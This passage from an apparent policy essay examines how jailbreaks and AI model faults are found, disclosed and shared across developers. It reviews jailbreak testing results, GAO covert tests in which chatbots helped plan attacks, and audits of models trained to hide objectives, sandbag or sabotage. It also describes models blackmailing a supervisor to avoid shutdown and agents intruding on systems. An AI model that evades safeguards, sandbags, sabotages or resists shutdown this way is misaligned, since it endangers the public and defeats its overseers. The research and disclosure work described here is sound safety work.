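*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government do the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in each report, reproduce the jailbreak, try it and its variants on models from across the industry, and rate the danger before anyone decided on a response. The Fable 5 case most clearly lacked the cross-industry testing, from which officials would have learned within days whether they were looking at one company's fault, everyone's fault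 or an ability that other models already offered freely. CNAS would also let the two agencies authorise public disclosure, which would enable them to alert every affected developer.

### What the threat of a ban does to reporting

The Fable 5 suspension probably affects finders in different ways, though its effects can only be inferred. A competitor has more reason to report a fault if the report could take a rival's product off the market, and may prefer to tell the government before the developer. Amazon had mixed interests because it makes its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic.

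Independent researchers may become more reluctant to report small faults if a report could cut off hundreds of millions of people from the model, including those who use it to secure their own systems. The directive barred foreign nationals even inside the United States, so a researcher from another country could have lost the access she needed to check the repair. She could still report only to the developer, but she couldn't be sure the report would stay private.

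Developers have conflicting incentives too. A company that fears a ban has good reason to fix faults quickly, and Anthropic now plans to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But a file of those reports could become evidence for the next ban or a lawsuit. Companies might respond by accepting reports only from people who sign a secrecy agreement.

Someone who finds a shared fault can't easily predict the result of reporting it. Proof that a jailbreak works on four leading models might get all four suspended, or it might persuade officials that singling out one makes no sense. One person described the outcome to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" that companies would not dare to defy. If officials committed to testing several models and publishing their criteria before restricting any, finders would have less to fear from reporting a minor fault. They might still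 hesitate to report a serious one, but a temporary suspension is easier to defend in that case.

### What developers tell each other

Developers can also warn one another directly. Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, lists its six members in *The AI Security Landscape* as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about three subjects, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as flaws such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to attack or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

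The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, while CERT/CC was still contacting companies about the two jailbreaks. Five of the eight companies named in CERT/CC's note are Forum members. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI (Grok's developer) are not, so even perfect sharing within the Forum would not have reached them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information about vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. It gives no figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many repairs resulted. Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could use the collections, and competitors have to be careful about antitrust law when they cooperate. But the Forum could publish totals and typical delays without revealing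 how any jailbreak works, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to disclose how much its members use the arrangement.

Sharing is also voluntary. A member that learns of a jailbreak through its bounty can keep it private, even if the finder has promised not to tell anyone else. The other members would then have to discover the fault themselves.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require reports from developers, but mainly about incidents. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after something has happened. A flaw that nobody has exploited may never enter such a system.

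California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of such incidents. The law's broader safety rules concern catastrophic risks, which an analysis by the California Assembly defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has misused it would therefore not normally count as a critical safety incident.

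Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, so California has one place that could collect reports about several companies. But a report has to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to state whether rival models have the same weakness. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and may show whether the office looks for weaknesses that rival models share.

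New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, Mondaq reported in April 2026. CalMatters reported in 2025 that the state would rewrite the act largely to match California's wording. If the reporting rules match too, they will leave the same gap.

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. Article 73, which Longpre and colleagues cite, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but an incident counts as serious only if it has led to harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

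None of these laws would have required anyone to report the Inception jailbreak when Kuzsmar found it. If someone had used it on one company's chatbot to cause a disaster, that company would have had to inform the authorities. The other seven companies would not have had to report anything, although their products had the same fault. It would have been up to the authorities to warn them.

### Whether repairs spread

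Telling every developer about a failure is useful only if they act on it. FAR.AI indirectly tested whether they do in July 2026 by trying well-known jailbreak methods on four companies' leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took 67 jailbreak components, mostly from papers, public code and online forums, and adapted them because companies often block the exact wording of a popular prompt. They combined the components into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random by software and 500 designed by an experienced tester.

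To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to pass three rounds in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in that field in the first round, at least half of 24 others in the second, and at least 75% of 72 requests in the third.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 designed by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
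|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the designed attacks worked on Grok 4.5. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But the successful attacks their automatic grader missed outnumbered the failed ones it counted as successes, and a gap this large is unlikely to come from grading errors.

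According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness the tests found belongs to a known type that already has a defence. Anthropic introduced its layered filters in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced similar defences that July, and both have described them publicly. A year later, two of their main competitors still hadn't matched that protection. Lack of information can't fully explain this, especially for Google, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and could also have learned about jailbreaks there. Good filters take time to build and annoy customers by blocking harmless requests, so a company may decide to accept more risk.

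Repairs can be uneven even within one company. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publishing. It intends to test new models as they come out, which should show whether xAI and Google use the report.

The results for Claude and GPT look hard to reconcile with *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative agency of the US Congress. GAO released the report, dated 16 October 2026, on 18 November. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to an electrical grid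 attack scenario. All four refused at first, but each gave usable help within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO had experts check the results and judged the plans largely viable.

Both findings can be true because the tests asked different questions.

| | FAR.AI | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Date of tests | July 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Main Claude and GPT models | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 4 and GPT-5 series |
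| Method | Fixed prompts, sent automatically | Investigators working for up to 12 hours |
| Success | At least 75% of 72 requests in a field | Usable help with one plan |
| Knowledge from elsewhere | Not used | Investigators added their own and consulted other sources |

Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* allows a comparison of the models' ages, but age probably explains only part of the difference, because FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The method seems to matter more. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, whereas a person can see which request the chatbot refused and try another approach. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. OpenAI may have fixed that flaw before July, but the case shows how a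 skilled attacker can succeed where a fixed list of prompts fails.

FAR.AI's result also does not rule out undiscovered jailbreaks among its own combinations. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With more than 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 might work. A few days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

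GAO's evidence can't show which company has the better safeguards, as GAO accepts, because it comes from one test per chatbot and two scenarios. It also doesn't establish a cross-model failure in the strict sense, because GAO hasn't shown that the same trigger worked on all four chatbots. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not made one.

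GAO presented the problem to all four developers, and each replied in writing before the report came out. It didn't tell them about the tests in advance, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, but it later discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. The report became public at least five months after the tests, and GAO withheld the prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish.

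All four companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the answers GAO had reviewed on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and rerunning old requests shows only that those requests now work less well. An investigator who was refused would have changed the request. To find out whether the stronger safeguards work, GAO would have to give its investigators another 12 hours with each company's current chatbot.

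## How much outside discovery misses

A long list of known failures doesn't by itself show whether outsiders have found nearly every failure or models have so many that anyone who looks will find one. OpenAI's glitch tokens were in its vocabulary for about four years before two researchers noticed them, and even a complete list of known failures would have omitted them during that time.

Investigators can use methods from other fields to estimate roughly how many faults searchers have missed. They can compare the faults that separate groups found, measure how often two people find the same fault, or plant faults and count how many searchers find.

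### Overlap between channels

*Capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, could also work for AI failures if two discovery channels searched independently. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 40% of a second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose researchers have found 20 failures and hobbyists have found 15, with six on both lists. The researchers found six of the hobbyists' 15, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all failures, there must be about 50. In general,

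*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each channel found, *m* is the number they have in common and *N* is the estimated total. The two lists contain 29 different failures, so about 21 remain undiscovered. With such small numbers the estimate is rough. If the lists had shared four failures instead of six, it would have been 75.

The estimate is too low when one group copies another's findings. Suppose the hobbyists found 12 of their 15 failures unaided, including three that the researchers also found, and copied the remaining three from the researchers' papers. Without the copied failures, the estimate is 20 × 12 / 3, or 80, which is 30 higher than with them. The groups that find AI failures copy each other a lot. Land and Bartolo's search for glitch tokens started from a forum post, and a company's red team told interviewers that it had copied Twitter users.

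The estimate is also too low when some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose each channel has a 50% chance of finding each of 20 obvious failures and a 5% chance of finding each of 200 obscure ones. On average, each channel will find ten of each kind, and the overlap between them will be 5 obvious failures and 0.5 obscure ones. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 5.5, or about 73, when the true total is 220. Failures that neither channel could find don't affect the estimate.

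The formula can also overestimate the total when two channels look for different kinds of failure. Courts find invented legal cases and bounty hunters find prompt injections, so their lists would hardly overlap. The formula would then give an enormous total, or no answer if the overlap were zero. It makes more sense to compare channels that look for the same kind of failure.

Estimating how much outside discovery misses would require a list of distinct failures and their finders, and no such list exists for AI. Companies keep many reports private, and Google has found it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A common reporting form such as FLARE-AI could supply better data if it asked finders whether they had already heard of a similar failure.

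### Independent rediscovery

Software security has better data on the related question of how often different people find the same flaw. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use in their own operations, which is more dangerous if others are likely to find them too.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied 207 flaws and the code to exploit them, which a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon divided the period into equal intervals and calculated what share of the group's secret flaws other people found and made public in each. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before becoming public, although a quarter lasted less than about a year and a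 half.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures in *Taking Stock* from the records of four widely used programs. They looked mostly at flaws of high or critical severity and counted how many had at least two separate finders.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
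| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The studies' results differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. Ablon measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled group had already found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties, whatever their skill, who reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Flaws that people report to a maker are also more varied than those a group keeps for use in attacks. In Chrome and Android, over 60% of the second reports arrived within a month of the first.

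Neither figure is exact. Herr and colleagues could hardly observe rediscovery after a fix came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. The records also omit some rediscoveries. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, years after it entered OpenSSL, but OpenSSL credits only one. Duplicates raised the count in the paper's first edition, from which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported a range of 15–20%. Herr and colleagues later removed these duplicates, which came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

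These figures also depend on imitation and on how easy each flaw is to find. Someone who sees a colleague report several flaws in a program may start searching it too. Easy flaws are more likely to have several finders. The bounty platform Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a second finder 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels. If the same is true of AI, outsiders will be worst at finding the most severe faults.

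Ablon points out that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws are numerous or that they are hard to find. In both cases, many probably remain undiscovered. But the rate doesn't give the total number of flaws, partly because once a flaw is fixed, other people can no longer find it.

Nobody seems to have measured a comparable rate for AI. ChatGPT's leak of its training data had several finders, and so did prompt injection, if Preamble's account is right. Cases like these can't provide a rate, because they leave out any fault that one person found and kept secret.

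Gray Swan's competition comes closer, because everyone attacked the same targets over the same period. Nine people came up with one of the five widely effective attack templates described earlier, while each of the other four had a single author. One in five is similar to the rate for Android, but five templates are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### Planted faults

A more direct test is to plant faults and count how many the searchers find. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults, and outsiders find eight of them along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the outsiders have found about 40% of the real faults too. That would put the total at about 30, with about 18 still undiscovered.

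Researchers have run many such tests on AI models, usually with one planted fault per model. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly and then trained it to hide this. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which later tried a new detection method on the model, one belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate.

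Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. The fourth reportedly had no access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) or its training data. One team's failure can't show that the lack of access was the cause, but a later experiment on the same model suggests that access matters. Anthropic built an AI agent to repeat the investigation, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data as key to success. Outsiders can't examine the internals of a closed model or search its training data.

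Other experiments changed the auditors' access or the kind of fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained models to sabotage work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, across 56 models.

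| Experiment | Auditor | Access beyond ordinary chat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | AI agent | Internals and training data | Found the objective in 13% of single runs, or 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Three or four people, 160 person-hours | Internals | Classified one of five models correctly |
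| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, 80 more person-hours | Permission to train the models | Classified two of five correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent, two hours | About 2,100 transcripts of simulated tasks | Classified all five models correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic | AI agent | None | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | AI agent | Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Found it in 58.0% of runs |

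The clearest difference is between models that hide a fault and models that don't. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to conceal anything, and the auditor found examples of open sabotage. Taylor's opponents trained models to fool the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors missed a sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest ones, which had strange but harmless habits meant to mislead them. Most of the cross-model failures that outsiders have found were not hidden. For example, anyone who checks can see that a chatbot has invented a package name.

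Access to a model's internals helped less consistently. In Sheshadri and colleagues' easiest group of models, tools for reading or altering internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the groups trained most strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the value of such tools depends on the fault. All of them helped reveal a planted racial bias, but one made a planted age bias harder to find.

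An auditor has to know how to use the extra information. Some tools in the *AuditBench* experiment produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, and others led it to pursue problems the model didn't have. In Treutlein's experiment, the AI agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarizing individual transcripts, but it lost those warnings when it combined thousands of summaries into averages and a final report. A person who read the worst transcripts found the other two saboteurs.

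In Taylor's experiment, training a model was more useful than looking inside it. Further training on one correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Outsiders can train open-weight models this way, but for closed models they depend on whatever training service the developer offers.

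The chat-only result in *AuditBench* is probably the closest to what an outsider can do with a commercial chatbot. The paper's best tool makes a model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which commercial chatbots generally don't allow. Using only chat, the agent missed the planted behaviour in almost two-thirds of runs, even though it had been told there was something to find and could make ten guesses. But the agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working briefly and alone, so a stronger agent or a crowd of people might do much better.

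Outsiders may miss more or less than two-thirds of real faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results for planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find, while deliberate concealment can make it harder. These experiments also tested small teams and AI agents rather than the public. A developer could learn more by planting a harmless oddity in a released chatbot and timing how long users took to report it.

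### Failures that developers found first

Failures that developers found first offer another check on how much outsiders miss. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it disclosed that the model had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to avoid being shut down. The larger study that followed, described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, covered 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Fortune (2025).

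VentureBeat reports that the researchers placed each model in a fictional company where it could read email and act without asking permission. They then threatened its goals or its continued operation. Willison reproduces the blackmail rates for one scenario, which was run 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% |
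| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, so the rates don't predict how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone. But the same situation produced the same behaviour in models from five rival companies.

Outsiders could probably have done this study. Anthropic presumably had no access to the internals of OpenAI's or Google's models and queried them much as a customer would. Running one scenario 100 times on each of 16 models takes 1,600 runs, which a university group could probably afford. Anthropic's main advantages were that it could test Claude Opus 4 before release and had staff whose job was to look for this sort of behaviour. Once it had disclosed the first result, anyone could have tried a similar scenario on other companies' models. Anthropic also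 published its methods, so others could repeat the tests.

Ordinary users were much less likely to find the blackmail, since few people give a chatbot control of a company's email and then threaten to replace it. In an account of similar tests on OpenAI's models, Anthropic argues that simulations catch behaviour that pre-release testing with real users is less likely to reveal. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic used simulated workplaces to find four more kinds of failure, with examples that include altering records and hiding a code change. The company also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though this is its own assessment.

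Other discoveries did need inside access. Anthropic found its agents' January 2026 break-in in its own transcripts, which no outsider could have searched. OpenAI traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o to a feature inside the model. Outsiders could have found the fault that the blackmail study reported, but they hadn't thought to look, or hadn't had the time or money.

### Many searchers and enormous use

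About 87% of the software flaws that Herr and colleagues counted had only one recorded finder, so many would probably have stayed open longer if that person had been doing something else. This supports relying on a large group of outsiders, since more searchers should find more flaws, particularly as each one tends to find less over time. But it also means that other flaws must go unfound because the right person never looked.

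Outsiders also have different blind spots. Academics measured invented package names that hobbyists would have overlooked, and users noticed flattery that OpenAI's release tests didn't cover. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar difference between methods. Using chat alone, their agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When the agent could also read transcripts from another automated auditor, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. The overall success rate fell slightly, so the transcripts were useful for supplementing independent searching but not for replacing it.

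Different kinds of searchers can all overlook the same fault. A small bias against one group of users, for example, would probably go unnoticed unless a researcher suspected it and ran a controlled comparison.

Heavy use mainly helps expose faults that users can see. If use alone were enough, flaws in popular software should come to light sooner. RAND's researchers found no such pattern in their data, and severe flaws didn't disappear faster than minor ones either, according to The Intercept (2017). Ablon cautions that the data may have been too limited to reveal these differences. Security flaws also differ from many AI failures in that ordinary use rarely exposes them, whereas every user of the April 2025 version of ChatGPT could see its flattery.

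### Where few outsiders can look

Some faults appear only under rare conditions. Heavy use can expose them if those conditions arise by chance, but not if they depend on who the user is. Some models in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models rarely found this behaviour. Millions of ordinary conversations wouldn't expose it either, because the models would behave properly in all of them. With a tool that made the models write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some of them. The users they wrote claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew where to look.

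People can also see evidence of a fault without recognising it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries that directly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Something similar probably happened at RubyGems, which mistook a flood of packages for a spam campaign. In five of the six cases of intrusion or unwanted activity described earlier, the public waited more than 90 days to learn whose agents were responsible. Such delays suggest that the count of known incidents is incomplete, since some of this year's may not come to light until next year.

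Hobbyists, bounty hunters and ordinary users cannot access models that a company uses only internally. Treutlein's saboteur models mostly sabotaged Anthropic's own work and behaved much better elsewhere, so the researchers expected them to be hard to distinguish from normal models without realistic examples of that work. Even through a public chat service, an outsider testing such a model might find nothing wrong. Outsiders can then discover an internal model's failures only when it harms them, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Employees can also notice problems, but OpenAI's staff had warnings before that attack and let testing continue.

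Faults are also harder to discover when a company offers its strongest model only to selected partners. Suppose 10,000 people at partner organisations each have 15 conversations a week with it. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million would show up about once every seven weeks. At the same rate of use, it would show up 12,000 times a week in a chatbot with 800 million users. The partners may also use the model for a narrow range of tasks, or have signed agreements that stop them from publishing what they find.

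Selected testers can make up for some of this with better access. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. But Taylor's team still misclassified three of five models after 240 person-hours, even though it included staff from the institute and could examine the models' internals and eventually train them. Real models may be less deceptive than the ones in that experiment, but a small team also has nobody else to catch what it overlooks.

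Outsiders who can't test a company's restricted model might find a fault in a weaker public one and warn the company that the restricted model may share it. This should work for faults that come from shared training text or a borrowed vocabulary. It is less promising for jailbreaks and prompt injections, because attacks in Gray Swan's competition transferred mostly from robust models to weaker ones, and outsiders can't develop attacks on a robust model without access to it.
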